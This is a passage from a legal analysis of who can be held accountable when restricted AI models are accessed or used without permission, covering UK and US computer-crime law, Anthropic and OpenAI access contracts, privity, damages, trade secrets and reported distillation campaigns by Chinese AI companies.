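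This makes the contractor case easier to prosecute than in the United States. The strangers caused a computer to act, they had no consent from anyone entitled to give it, and any effort to avoid detection would help prove they knew that. Access through an unadvertised web address is also easier to prosecute. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, for altering a web address on a charity appeal's site to see whether he could reach other directories. He said he had feared the site was fraudulent. The judge accepted that he meant no harm and fined him £400.

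The two countries differ most on misuse of genuine access. In a 1999 case about an American Express employee who accessed customer accounts outside her assigned work, the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that permission to view some data does not extend to other data of the same kind. British prosecutors have since regularly charged police officers who looked up records without a policing reason, which is close to what Van Buren did. An analyst who used an approved model for a forbidden purpose would therefore face a more serious risk in Britain. The charge would still be untested, because the analyst had consent to use that model and the defence would argue that only the reason was wrong.

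Section 3A makes it a separate offence to supply or obtain an article, including electronic data, for use in a section 1 crime. Someone in Britain who buys a stolen key could therefore commit an offence before sending any request to the model.

### Whether existing criminal law is enough

There is a good argument that legislators do not need to add to existing law. The computer-crime statutes already cover the thief, the seller and the buyer, and conspiracy law extends them to helpers. CNA's *US charges suspected Russian hacker with facilitating cyber campaign* reported in June 2026 that American prosecutors had charged Denis Obrezko, who was arrested in Thailand, with conspiring to commit unauthorised access. The evidence against him included payments for a server and a domain name that others allegedly used in attacks. If prosecutors can bring such a case against a supplier of infrastructure,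 they can bring one against someone who supplies a key to a restricted model. On this view, the remaining gaps are deliberate. Mann's *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* describes how firmly the Supreme Court rejected the government's broad reading. Making it a crime to break an AI company's terms would, on the same view, let private companies define offences, a power the Court refused them.

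An outsider who uses a restricted model out of curiosity, without profit or any further crime, would probably face at most a year in prison, the same maximum as for snooping in a stranger's email. The heavier penalties for obtaining information depend on money, other wrongdoing and previous convictions, not on how dangerous the model is. Congress has based computer-crime penalties on danger before. Sellars's *Legal Tactics in Cybersecurity Research* lists the CFAA's separate offence of obtaining classified or atomic energy information that could be used to injure the United States, which carries up to ten years. Congress could conceivably do the same for the most capable models, although a prosecutor would then have to prove what a model could do.

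Criminal law rarely applies to a vendor or access holder that was only careless, and in the United States, using authorised access for a forbidden purpose is not in itself a computer crime. An approved user who attacks somebody still commits an ordinary computer crime against the victim, so the second gap mainly concerns approved users who have not yet attacked anyone. For example, an analyst who uses a restricted model to build a private stock of exploits, and tests them only on machines the analyst's firm owns, has broken the terms of access and may have created a serious danger. The analyst probably could not be charged under federal computer-crime law without selling the exploits, using them or planning to do either.

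General law therefore covers people who steal keys, sell stolen keys or knowingly use them, and it probably covers outsiders who borrow a contractor's credential. It is least likely to cover approved users who use the model for a forbidden purpose, who are also the users most likely to have signed a contract.

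## Contract: who has promised what, and what breach costs

An approved user who uses a restricted model for a forbidden purpose has usually agreed to the developer's terms, so contract law covers this misuse, which American computer-crime law mostly does not. The developer can sue without a prosecutor and without proving a guilty mind. A customer that promised to keep outsiders off its account is in breach if they get in, even if it was careful. But a contract generally binds only the people who made it, and those who use a restricted model without permission often have no contract with the developer. A developer that wins is also usually entitled only to money for losses it can prove, and unauthorised use may cause it little measurable loss.

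### The chain of promises

A developer has separate contracts with each access holder, each cloud company that hosts the model, and the vendors that supply testers or data workers. Access holders and vendors have their own contracts with their staff. Each promise is made between the parties to one of these contracts. For example, a freelance tester typically owes duties to the vendor that pays for the work, and the vendor owes duties to the developer, but the tester may have promised the developer nothing.

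The terms also depend on how the customer reaches the model. OpenAI's addendum for its vetted security programme, Trusted Access for Cyber (now called Daybreak), normally supplements its general business contract, but customers who use the programme through Amazon Bedrock come under a different agreement. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require customers on Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI to comply with their agreements with those hosts as well. Anthropic generally cannot see what these customers send or receive unless they use models it has designated for safety review. A company trying to enforce a promise may therefore need another company's records to prove the breach.

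The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as published in November 2026, with OpenAI's addendum and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's general business contract.

| Subject | Anthropic's commercial terms | OpenAI's business contract and cyber addendum |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing credentials | No express ban on lending a key, but no resale without approval; the customer is responsible for all activity under its account | No sharing with third parties and no sale or transfer of API keys; the customer is responsible for all activity under its credentials |
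| Permitted purpose | Uses that comply with the Usage Policy and any programme terms | Legitimate, defensive and authorised security work by the customer's own personnel |
| Audit | The customer must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify its identity and use | OpenAI may demand further documents or assurances |
| Notice of a breach | Promptly, if the customer believes its account is compromised | Immediately, on knowledge or reasonable suspicion of unauthorised use, including use for an unapproved purpose |
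| Suspension | On reasonable belief that there is a violation or a risk to the service | Whenever OpenAI thinks it necessary, without a refund |
| Indemnity (a promise to cover another party's liabilities) | The customer covers third-party claims over its uses that break Anthropic's policies | The customer covers third-party liabilities from any use of its credentials that breaks the addendum |
| Cap on the customer's liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for indemnities | None under the addendum |
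| Disputes | Arbitration in San Francisco or Dublin after 45 days of informal talks; either side may still seek an injunction | Mandatory arbitration after 60 days of informal talks |

The contracts differ most in how they cap the customer's liability. Under Anthropic's standard terms, a customer that lets outsiders use the model owes at most what it paid over the previous year, and nothing for Anthropic's lost revenue or goodwill. OpenAI's general contract also caps liability at twelve months of payments, with exceptions such as gross negligence and wilful misconduct, but the addendum removes the limits on what the customer can owe. A small security firm with access to OpenAI's cyber programme could therefore owe many times what it has ever paid OpenAI.

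Neither company reserves a right in these documents to inspect a customer's premises or records. The audit clause in OpenAI's business contract instead lets the customer request reports on OpenAI's own security. For its designated models, Anthropic may keep and review customers' prompts and the model's replies even if it has agreed with a customer not to retain data, which partly substitutes for a right to inspect.

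The duties to give notice depend on what the customer knows, so a company that never checks who is using its keys may have nothing to report. OpenAI's wording reduces this problem by including reasonable suspicion, but a customer with no system for detecting misuse arguably still complies, because it has no warning signs to ignore.

OpenAI's addendum covers customers approved under a false identity. The customer warrants that everything in its application is correct, so it is responsible for any error, even an honest one, and a false or misleading answer is a material breach. The person who submits the form must pass a check of a government identity document, but has to confirm only that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge after proper inquiry. Both promises are worth little if the applicant is a front company with no assets and the identity document is forged.

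Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which apply to individuals, forbid users from sharing a login or API key with anyone. The commercial terms contain nothing as explicit. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individuals who use ChatGPT, presumably including those with Daybreak Blue, and provide for arbitration.

### Terms that outsiders cannot read

OpenAI's addendum is unusual in being public. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* include a section on trusted-access and verification programmes, but it does not set out the additional terms that may apply. Applicants see any such terms before they receive access and must accept them. An archived copy of the document has no such section, so Anthropic seems to have added it as these programmes grew.

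The contracts that matter most to the Mythos Preview incident are not public. They include Anthropic's contracts with the vendors that supply evaluation workers and the Project Glasswing terms, of which Anthropic has disclosed only the restriction to cybersecurity. Large customers often negotiate their own agreements, and OpenAI's addendum gives a signed enterprise agreement priority over the standard business contract. Vendors that want to build OpenAI's cyber models into services for outside customers must use a separate partner programme, because OpenAI limits ordinary Daybreak access to internal work.

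The standard terms are therefore only a guide to what a Glasswing partner owes. For example, they cap Anthropic's liability for pre-release and preview services at $1,000 or the customer's fees for the past year, whichever is less. Mythos Preview sounds like such a service, but a partner such as JPMorganChase may well have negotiated different terms.

Even public terms can leave responsibility unclear. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined 15 routes by which academics and non-profit researchers could get access to advanced AI or computing power, as described on 19 September 2026. Ten met the study's criteria, six of them run by OpenAI or Anthropic. Two separate AI-assisted reviews coded the public documents, and both found that nine of the ten programmes stated who could apply. But one review found that five programmes did not state who was liable for use and for added participants,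 and the other found seven.

The reviews showed only modest agreement on whether a duty to administer an account amounts to liability for what happens on it (Cohen's kappa was 0.355, where zero means chance-level agreement and one means perfect agreement). The finding also concerns programme documents, and a general contract may fill the gap. Anthropic's commercial terms, where they apply, make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. Most of the programmes offer free or discounted access to ordinary models, so the study is at best indirect evidence about restricted ones. The programme closest to restricted access is Anthropic's verification programme for the life sciences.

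The study does point to a practical problem in working out who the customer is. Under one Anthropic plan, a verified lead researcher can add other members of the lab. Lavinda, who had received a workspace with 25 seats, asked the university's IT department whether using it complied with university policy, and had no substantive answer after 18 days. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid people to accept them on behalf of an organisation they have no authority to bind. If a professor accepts anyway and a student lends the account to a friend, the university can argue that it never agreed to the terms, and the professor may be personally responsible for the breach.

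### Why an outsider may have broken no promise

Because of privity, a developer generally has no contract claim against someone who buys a stolen key. The buyer has promised nothing to the developer or to the company that lost the key. The same is true of people who join a contractor's session. They may have violated computer-crime law, but they are not bound by a promise that someone else made.

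Anthropic and OpenAI both make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, with no exception for theft. Read literally, this means a company whose key is stolen must pay for the thief's usage. The company could reply that being responsible for activity does not mean guaranteeing that no criminal will ever get in. An arbitrator might accept that argument if the company had protected its keys and reported the theft quickly.

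A developer could try to show that the outsiders agreed to its terms. Anthropic's commercial terms take effect when a customer first accesses the service, even if the customer never clicks to accept them. But American courts generally require that people had reasonable notice of the terms and did something to show they accepted them. A person who enters through someone else's session may never see a page that mentions the terms.

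Members of a forum devoted to unreleased models probably have their own Claude accounts, which gives Anthropic a better argument. Anyone with an account has accepted the consumer terms, which forbid bypassing Anthropic's protective measures. But those terms cover Anthropic's products for individuals, and a restricted model reached through a vendor is a different service under a different contract. Anthropic would have to persuade a court that a promise about one service extends to the other.

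### Ways round privity

Developers can reduce the problem by requiring each party in the chain to impose the same duties on the next. Anthropic's confidentiality clause, for example, lets a customer share Anthropic's confidential information only with employees, agents and advisers who need it and have accepted duties at least as protective. The customer is responsible for what they do with it. If a contractor reveals where an unreleased model is hosted, the developer can claim against the vendor, and the vendor can claim against the contractor. Such clauses do not bind someone at the end of the chain who has no contract, and they depend on each company being willing to pursue the next.

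A developer could also enforce a contract between two other parties if those parties intended to give it that right. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the California Supreme Court set three conditions. The outsider must benefit from the contract, providing that benefit must have been a motivating purpose for the parties, and allowing the claim must be consistent with their objectives and reasonable expectations. A tester's agreement with a vendor would probably qualify if it named the developer and allowed it to enforce the confidentiality rules. Without such wording, a court might see the vendor's own interests as the contract's main purpose.

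In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 gives a third party rights under a contract if the contract expressly provides for them, or if a term is meant to benefit the third party and nothing shows that the contracting parties intended otherwise. Ireland has no general law of this kind, and Irish law governs Anthropic's standard terms for customers in Britain and the European Economic Area. Anthropic's consumer terms already name its suppliers as intended beneficiaries of the limits on liability. But a third party cannot use such rights to sue someone outside the contract, because a contract cannot impose duties on people who have not agreed to it.

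The outsiders themselves are most exposed to a claim for interference with contract. In California, the developer must show that:

- it had a valid contract with someone else;
- the outsider knew about the contract;
- the outsider acted intentionally to cause a breach or disruption;
- a breach or disruption followed; and
- the developer suffered a loss as a result.

In the contractor case, the developer has a contract with the vendor. To be liable, the outsiders must have known the contract existed, but they need not have read it. People who know that their friend tests models for a vendor, and who choose harmless prompts to avoid detection, will have trouble denying that knowledge. They could more plausibly argue that the friend offered access unprompted and that they persuaded nobody to break a promise. That defence would be weaker in California, where courts accept that a defendant intended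 to disrupt a contract if the disruption was substantially certain to follow. English courts look more closely at whether the defendant procured the breach.

The California Supreme Court held in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020) that interfering with a contract that either side may end at will is actionable only if the defendant also did something independently wrongful. Anthropic's standard terms allow either side to leave without giving a reason, so a defendant could invoke this decision. Unauthorised access to a computer would count as independently wrongful, so the contract claim may depend on the computer-crime question it was meant to avoid.

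Microsoft based its interference claim against Storm-2139 on its contracts with the customers whose keys the group had allegedly stolen. No judgment on that claim has become public.

### Proving a loss

Damages for breach of contract are meant to put claimants in the position they would have been in if the other side had kept its promise. If outsiders use a restricted model to build a few websites, the developer is hardly worse off than it would have been without the breach. It has lost some computing time and has probably paid people to investigate. It may also have lost the confidence of customers or regulators, but that loss is hard to value, and Anthropic's standard terms exclude it. If a user attacks a hospital with the model's help, the hospital suffers the largest loss. The developer can recover its share of that loss only if the hospital makes a claim against it and the indemnity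 applies.

Investigation costs are the most promising item of damages. Under Anthropic's terms, a customer could still dispute them by arguing that they are "incidental" or "consequential" damages, which the terms exclude. OpenAI's addendum removes both that argument and the liability cap, but OpenAI would still have to show that the breach caused the expense and that the expense was reasonable.

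Deliberate wrongdoing may also make a cap on damages unenforceable. In 2025 the California Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury to another person or their property. The parties may still limit damages for a pure breach of contract, even an intentional one. The cap would probably still protect an analyst's employer that broke only its promise about permitted purposes.

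A contract can avoid these difficulties by fixing in advance the sum owed for a breach. Under section 1671 of the California Civil Code, such a clause in a business contract is valid unless the party resisting it shows that it was unreasonable when the parties signed. The state's Supreme Court explained in *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998) that the sum must bear a reasonable relationship to the range of losses the parties could have expected. A developer that knew its investigations usually cost between $100,000 and $300,000 could probably defend a charge of $200,000 per incident. It would have more trouble defending a $10 million charge chosen to frighten customers, unless it could show a real prospect of losses on that scale.

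English courts are more willing to enforce a sum fixed in advance for breach. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, although the operator had lost nothing. The judges asked whether the sum was out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in making drivers comply. Keeping a dangerous model away from unvetted users looks like a much stronger interest than managing parking spaces. Irish courts still apply an older test of whether the sum was a genuine estimate of the likely loss.

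Some technology companies already set damages for breach in their terms. In 2024 the social network X set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone accesses in breach of its limits. The standard Anthropic and OpenAI terms compared above set no sum for credential sharing or unauthorised use. Adding one to a programme agreement would be easy, and vetted customers have at least read the agreement, but the clause would apply only to people who had signed.

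Courts occasionally order a party that breaks a contract to give up its profit when the other side cannot prove a loss. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a former CIA officer had published a book without submitting it for review as he had promised. The Supreme Court took his earnings from the book, reasoning that the government could not quantify the harm. The decision relied heavily on the trust inherent in his job, so it is an uncertain precedent for an ordinary contractor. The remedy would be most useful against an insider who sold access to a model, since one who gave access away would have no profit to surrender.

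### A vendor whose contractor shares access

Suppose a developer pays a vendor $2 million a year for testers. The contract allows only named testers to use the developer's models, makes the vendor responsible for what they do, and caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. One tester lets five friends use a restricted model for three weeks. They send 100 million input tokens, which cost $2,500 at the $25 per million Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview. The developer then spends $180,000 investigating.

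The vendor has broken its contract even though it didn't know about the sharing. The developer can claim up to $182,500, which is well below the cap. To recover the full amount, it would have to persuade an arbitrator that all of the investigation was necessary. The developer can also end the contract if the breach is serious enough. It can stop sending work without a ruling, and losing that $2 million a year would hurt the vendor far more than paying damages.

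The vendor can then claim against the tester for breaking the rules the vendor passed down. It will probably recover little, because few freelance testers have $182,500, and it may prefer to dismiss the tester. The developer has no contract claim against the tester unless the tester signed an undertaking in its favour or the vendor's agreement gave it enforceable rights. It could sue the tester and the friends for interference, but it would need to identify the friends and prove that they knew about the contract. Even if it won, it could not collect the same $182,500 twice.

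The result changes if the careless user's employer is a customer. Suppose a small security firm has paid Anthropic $60,000 in the past year under the standard terms, and one of its analysts lends a key to five friends with the same consequences. The cap limits Anthropic's claim to $60,000, and the claim would be much smaller if investigation costs count as incidental damages. Under OpenAI's addendum, the same firm could owe the full $182,500. If the firm had used only free credits, it would have paid no fees, so the cap would reduce Anthropic's claim to zero.

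In this example, the vendor meets all four conditions for enforceable accountability, because it owes a duty to a developer that can prove a breach and stop paying it. The tester meets them more weakly, and the friends do so only if the developer can identify them and win an unusual claim.

### Whether AI terms are enforceable at all

A more fundamental objection is that AI companies' terms may be unenforceable even against people who accepted them. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, make the fullest case for this. Peter Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton and Mark Lemley is a law professor at Stanford. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

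1. Copyright probably does not protect a model's weights or its outputs. The weights may be purely functional, and the companies generally claim no ownership of what their models produce.
2. A licence is permission to do something the owner could otherwise forbid. If nobody owns the weights or outputs, there may be nothing to license.
3. The terms must then stand as ordinary contracts under state law. Some courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law leaves free, a doctrine called pre-emption.
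4. A contract binds only people who dealt with the company. Anyone who finds a model's output online can use it freely.
5. Other laws, including the CFAA, offer limited help.
6. Users break the terms constantly, yet apart from suspending some accounts, no developer has sought damages or an injunction to enforce them.
7. The terms are therefore a doubtful safeguard, and policymakers should not rely on them.

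There is a strong case that developers hold no copyright in their models' outputs. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them the authors of an output, and Anthropic and OpenAI assign whatever rights they have in outputs to their customers. Whether copyright protects weights is less clear. A developer could argue that its engineers' choices shaped them, but an automatic process sets the numbers, and US courts have not settled the question.

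Copyright matters little for restricted models. Henderson and Lemley focus mainly on models whose weights anyone can download and on outputs that circulate freely, whereas a restricted model stays on a server and the developer sells access to it. The two acknowledge that the law treats access to information differently from copying it, and that AI companies sell access to the computers that generate the replies. A promise not to share a credential does not depend on copyright, just as a gym does not need copyright in its equipment to forbid members to lend their cards.

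Pre-emption is also a problem for only some clauses. The federal Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago nevertheless enforced a licence restricting commercial use of telephone listings that copyright did not protect, reasoning that a contract affects only those who agree to it. A federal appeals court in New York took a stricter view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a lyrics website, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms, and the court held that this was in substance a copyright claim and therefore pre-empted.

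Even under the New York court's approach, a ban on sharing credentials should survive, because lending a password does not infringe copyright. A ban on distillation is much more vulnerable, since it restricts the reuse of uncopyrightable text. Rules about permitted purposes fall in between. A promise to attack only systems whose owners consent governs conduct and does not resemble any right that copyright grants, but a promise not to publish an exploit that the model wrote looks more like a restriction on copying. Henderson and Lemley themselves think that rules about responsible use are more likely to survive than rules against competition.

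Their point about people who never dealt with the company is correct, and it applies fully to the buyer of a stolen key. They also question whether many users of AI models have entered a valid contract at all, but this doubt is less relevant to approved users. An applicant who fills in a form, confirms authority to bind a company and accepts programme terms before receiving access has agreed to those terms in a way that few website visitors do.

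Developers have not sued to enforce their terms, and Henderson and Lemley infer that this is probably because their legal position is doubtful. They note that these companies can afford lawyers and that suitable cases exist, such as people who used open image models to make sexual images of others without consent. In 2024 it was San Francisco's City Attorney, not a model's creator, who sued website operators over such images. Another possible explanation is that suspending an account works immediately and costs almost nothing, while a lawsuit over a small, hard-to-prove loss would cost more than it recovered. Even a developer with a sound contract might therefore choose suspension over a lawsuit.

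Microsoft's action against Storm-2139 is the closest to a counterexample. It shows that a company hosting a model can get a court order against people who misuse access, which weakens the claim that other laws offer little help. It does not test the terms, because Microsoft did not allege that the defendants had broken a contract with it. Microsoft also did not create the image model involved.

No court judgment awarding Anthropic or OpenAI damages for breach of their access terms appears to have become public by early December 2026. Either company could still have recovered money from an approved customer privately, because both require arbitration in their standard business terms, and arbitrators' decisions usually stay private unless somebody asks a court to enforce or overturn them. A claim against an outsider who never accepted an arbitration clause would normally go to court, where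 the filing would usually be public.

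## Trade secrets and the copying of a model's capabilities

Trade-secret law can apply to people who have signed no contract, so it offers one way around the privity problem. Anyone who acquires a trade secret with reason to know it was stolen is liable to its owner. But the law protects only information that its owner has kept secret. Someone who uses a restricted model to build a website may not have taken any such information, and a rival that trains its own model on millions of the restricted model's replies may have gained a great deal without taking any either.

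### What the statute protects

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. Under *Definitions* (2021), section 1839 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, a trade secret can be almost any business, scientific or technical information that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

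A person misappropriates a trade secret by acquiring it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone used improper means to get it. Disclosing or using a secret without consent is also misappropriation if the person got it by improper means, or knew that it came through someone who had a duty to protect it. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaking a duty of secrecy or persuading someone to break one. They do not include reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it.

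The court can order the defendant to stop. It can also award damages for the owner's loss plus any further gain the defendant made, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award an additional sum of up to twice that amount.

Stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The prosecutor must prove that the defendant meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. A separate offence, with a maximum of 15 years, applies if the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of both offences for taking documents about the company's AI chips and data centres.

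### What an unauthorised user has taken

Model weights are a developer's clearest trade secret. They are technical information, they are very expensive to produce, and developers of closed models work hard to protect them. In the four test cases, however, nobody copies the weights.

Computing time is at the other extreme. An outsider who runs prompts on someone else's servers has taken a service rather than information, so the taking falls under computer-crime and fraud law, not trade-secret law.

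The model's replies are information, but the developer may not own them. Only the owner of a trade secret can sue over its misuse, and Anthropic and OpenAI assign their rights in outputs to their customers. If a bank uses a restricted model to find a flaw in its own software, the report of that flaw may well be the bank's secret. The bank could then sue a contractor who leaked it.

Knowledge of an unreleased product can also be a trade secret, and Apple and OpenAI are suing each other on roughly this basis. Engadget's *OpenAI countersues Apple and accuses it of stealing trade secrets* quotes a filing that accuses former Apple employees of downloading confidential files about unreleased hardware. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employee who left for Apple took files about unreleased device* reports OpenAI's allegation that a departing employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased product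 to a personal account and later gave Apple's leadership a presentation on it. OpenAI denies Apple's allegations, and Apple says it has found no evidence for OpenAI's. The case will probably go to trial in October 2027.

The group that gained access to Mythos Preview learned fewer secrets because Anthropic announced the model the same day. The source's claim that the group could also access other unreleased models matters more. Those models' names, abilities and release timing could be valuable to a competitor, and acquiring such information is enough for a civil claim even if nobody uses it. Friends who persuade a tester to show them an unannounced model may have induced a breach of a duty of secrecy, which the statute lists as an improper means. But if they are hobbyists who tell nobody, the developer's loss and their own gain would both be almost nothing, so damages would be tiny.

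### Whether restricted access makes secrecy easier to prove

A developer keeps its weights equally secret whether it sells access to everyone or to 50 vetted companies. But restricting access affects the secrecy of what users can observe, such as how the model approaches a problem and where it fails. Competitors can readily discover these things by proper means if the model is public, because anyone can study it and publish the results. With a restricted model, the people who could discover them have passed vetting and usually owe duties of confidence.

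*Trinidad v. OpenAI*, decided in California in January 2026, shows why those duties matter. The plaintiff said that OpenAI had taken AI "frameworks" she developed while using its public tool. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* explains that the judge dismissed her trade-secret claim because she had voluntarily shared her ideas with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential. By the same reasoning, a developer that shows a model to users without binding them to secrecy will struggle to claim that what they see is a trade secret. A developer that vets users, makes them accept confidentiality terms and records their activity has much better evidence that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets.

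Restricting access to a model does not guarantee trade secret protection, however. Anthropic published a long account of what Mythos Preview could do, and everything in it ceased to be secret. A trade secret claim also weakens as access grows, since a secret known to thousands of people at 200 organisations is harder to defend than one known to a few engineers.

A vendor's lapse probably does not defeat the claim. The statute requires reasonable measures, and no system of control stops every dishonest insider. In *E. I. duPont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers flew over a half-built chemical plant and took pictures that could reveal a secret process. A federal appeals court held that DuPont did not have to roof over the building site to keep its protection. If one tester breaks a confidentiality agreement, that breach is itself an improper means, and it would be odd if it also destroyed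 the right to sue. The answer would be different if the developer knew that testers routinely shared accounts and did nothing, or if the vendor owed no duty of secrecy.

Publishing a trade secret weakens its legal protection more than guarding it carelessly does. If someone leaks the address of an unreleased model on a public forum, the address soon stops being secret, and people who read it after that have not misappropriated anything. The developer can still sue whoever leaked it.

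### How distillation works

To distil a model, a company collects prompts that exercise the skills it wants to copy, such as fixing bugs in software. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the replies. It discards the poor ones and trains its own model, the student, to produce answers like the rest. It can also have the teacher grade the student's answers and use the grades as the reward in further training. The company does all this without obtaining the teacher's weights, which stay on the developer's servers.

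AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. They had allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, in breach of Anthropic's terms and its ban on commercial access from China. That is an average of roughly 670 per account, so most of the accounts may have looked unremarkable individually. Anthropic says it noticed repetitive prompts and coordinated timing, and identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from industry partners.

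In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including the original three. The table gives the figures from both disclosures.

| Company | Disclosure | Period | Exchanges | Main targets or methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | February | Not stated | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Moonshot AI | February | Not stated | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, computer use and vision |
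| DeepSeek | February | Not stated | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading and replies that avoid censored topics |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million | Written reasoning, software engineering and long tasks |
| Moonshot AI | September | May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning, partly from its own customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning, partly from its own customers' requests |
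| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and the cleaning of training data |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replays of its own users' sessions |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the total from seven months earlier. This increase is not a reliable measure of growth, because the two totals cover different periods and Anthropic may have become better at detecting distillation.

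All these campaigns targeted models that Anthropic sells to the public. The company said it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Restricting access therefore seems to have protected those models so far, at least from distillation that Anthropic could detect.

The evidence comes largely from Anthropic, which has an interest in the outcome. It competes with the firms it accuses, and its February post used the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. But other American companies report similar activity. Just Security notes that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024, and that Google documented attempts on its Gemini models. OpenAI made its own allegations in a February letter to American lawmakers, according to WYSU (2026).

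On 8 September three US agencies, including the FBI, issued a joint warning that, according to MeriTalk, named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international brand). Anthropic had also accused five of them. China rejects the claims. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) adds that American developers are open to a similar complaint about their own use of pirated books and scraped articles.

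### The trade in logs

A company can get training data by buying records of other people's conversations with a model. Many people in China reach Claude through resellers known as transfer stations, which pass on users' requests and hide their origin. Lawfare reports that users pay as much as 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. The resellers can afford this partly because they collect free sign-up credits in bulk and sell records of their users' conversations to model makers.

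According to Anthropic's September report, SenseTime bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors, which had obtained them from applications and routing services that logged their users' exchanges. MiniMax allegedly ran its own reseller through a shell company that offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models.

A buyer of conversation logs is harder to hold accountable than a company that opens fake accounts. The buyer has not accessed the developer's computers and may never have accepted the developer's terms. Some of the conversations come from legitimate users, as Tom's Hardware observes, and a customer who sells a record of an ordinary conversation reveals little that the developer kept secret.

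The developer must also show that the buyer at least had reason to know that the secret came from a wrongdoer, which can be difficult. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that in June 2026 a California judge dismissed xAI's claim because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. A lab that buys logs from a broker can similarly say that it did not know how the broker got them, though MiniMax would find that difficult if it owned the reseller.

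### Compulife v. Newman

The best precedent for treating mass extraction as misappropriation is Judge Brasher's opinion in *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (2024), a case about life insurance quotes. Compulife's software compares quotes using an encrypted database of rates, some of which insurers supply before they publish them. The public can also get individual quotes from Compulife's website. David Rutstein, a former insurance agent permanently banned from the profession, obtained the software by misleading the company into thinking he worked with a licensed user. An employee of the defendants then supervised the automated collection of millions of quotes from the website. The defendants used these quotes on competing sites, and Compulife's sales fell.

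The case reached the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, twice. Proskauer's *Wholesale scraping of public data may be trade secret misappropriation* (2020) summarises the first decision, under which looking up quotes by hand would generally be proper but using software to take a large part of the database could be improper. In 2024 the court upheld a finding that the copying was improper, relying partly on the *duPont* case, in which the photographers had lost although they broke no other law. The court also left in place an injunction, $184,225.87 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages.

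A developer could adapt the reasoning as follows:

1. A single reply from a model is not secret, just as a single quote was not.
2. The underlying asset can still be secret, as the database was.
3. Permission to use a service normally does not extend to taking enough from it to build a substitute.
4. Extraction on that scale is therefore improper, even if each request would be lawful by itself.

Tiwari, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in November 2026, doubts the analogy. Compulife gave website visitors only implicit permission, but an API customer has express permission to send requests. The court also noted that the defendants could not have collected the quotes without copying the order of Compulife's copyrighted code, whereas a distiller copies no code. Tiwari concludes that Congress should extend the idea of improper means to large-scale extraction through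 authorised accounts.

The point about permission is right for an American competitor that buys access under its own name. It is much weaker for the campaigns Anthropic describes, because people who open accounts with false identities got permission by misrepresentation, which is expressly listed in the statute as improper means. In those cases the developer has little need to rely on *Compulife* to prove improper means.

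The developer's harder task is to identify a secret that the distiller took. The defendants in Compulife obtained part of the database, because each quote was a piece of it. A distiller gets replies and a student model whose weights differ from the teacher's. The developer could say that the secret is the model's ability to reason, but customers see that ability every time they use the product. The distiller would reply that it had studied a product's behaviour and built something similar, which is reverse engineering. Courts generally allow reverse engineering only when the person got the product honestly, so the defence would work better for a paying customer than for someone with 5,000 fake accounts.

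A high volume of requests is also weaker evidence of misconduct for a model than for a website. Compulife's site served people, and no person could have looked up millions of quotes. An API is designed to take requests from software. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. An ordinary company running automated coding tools could plausibly match that average.

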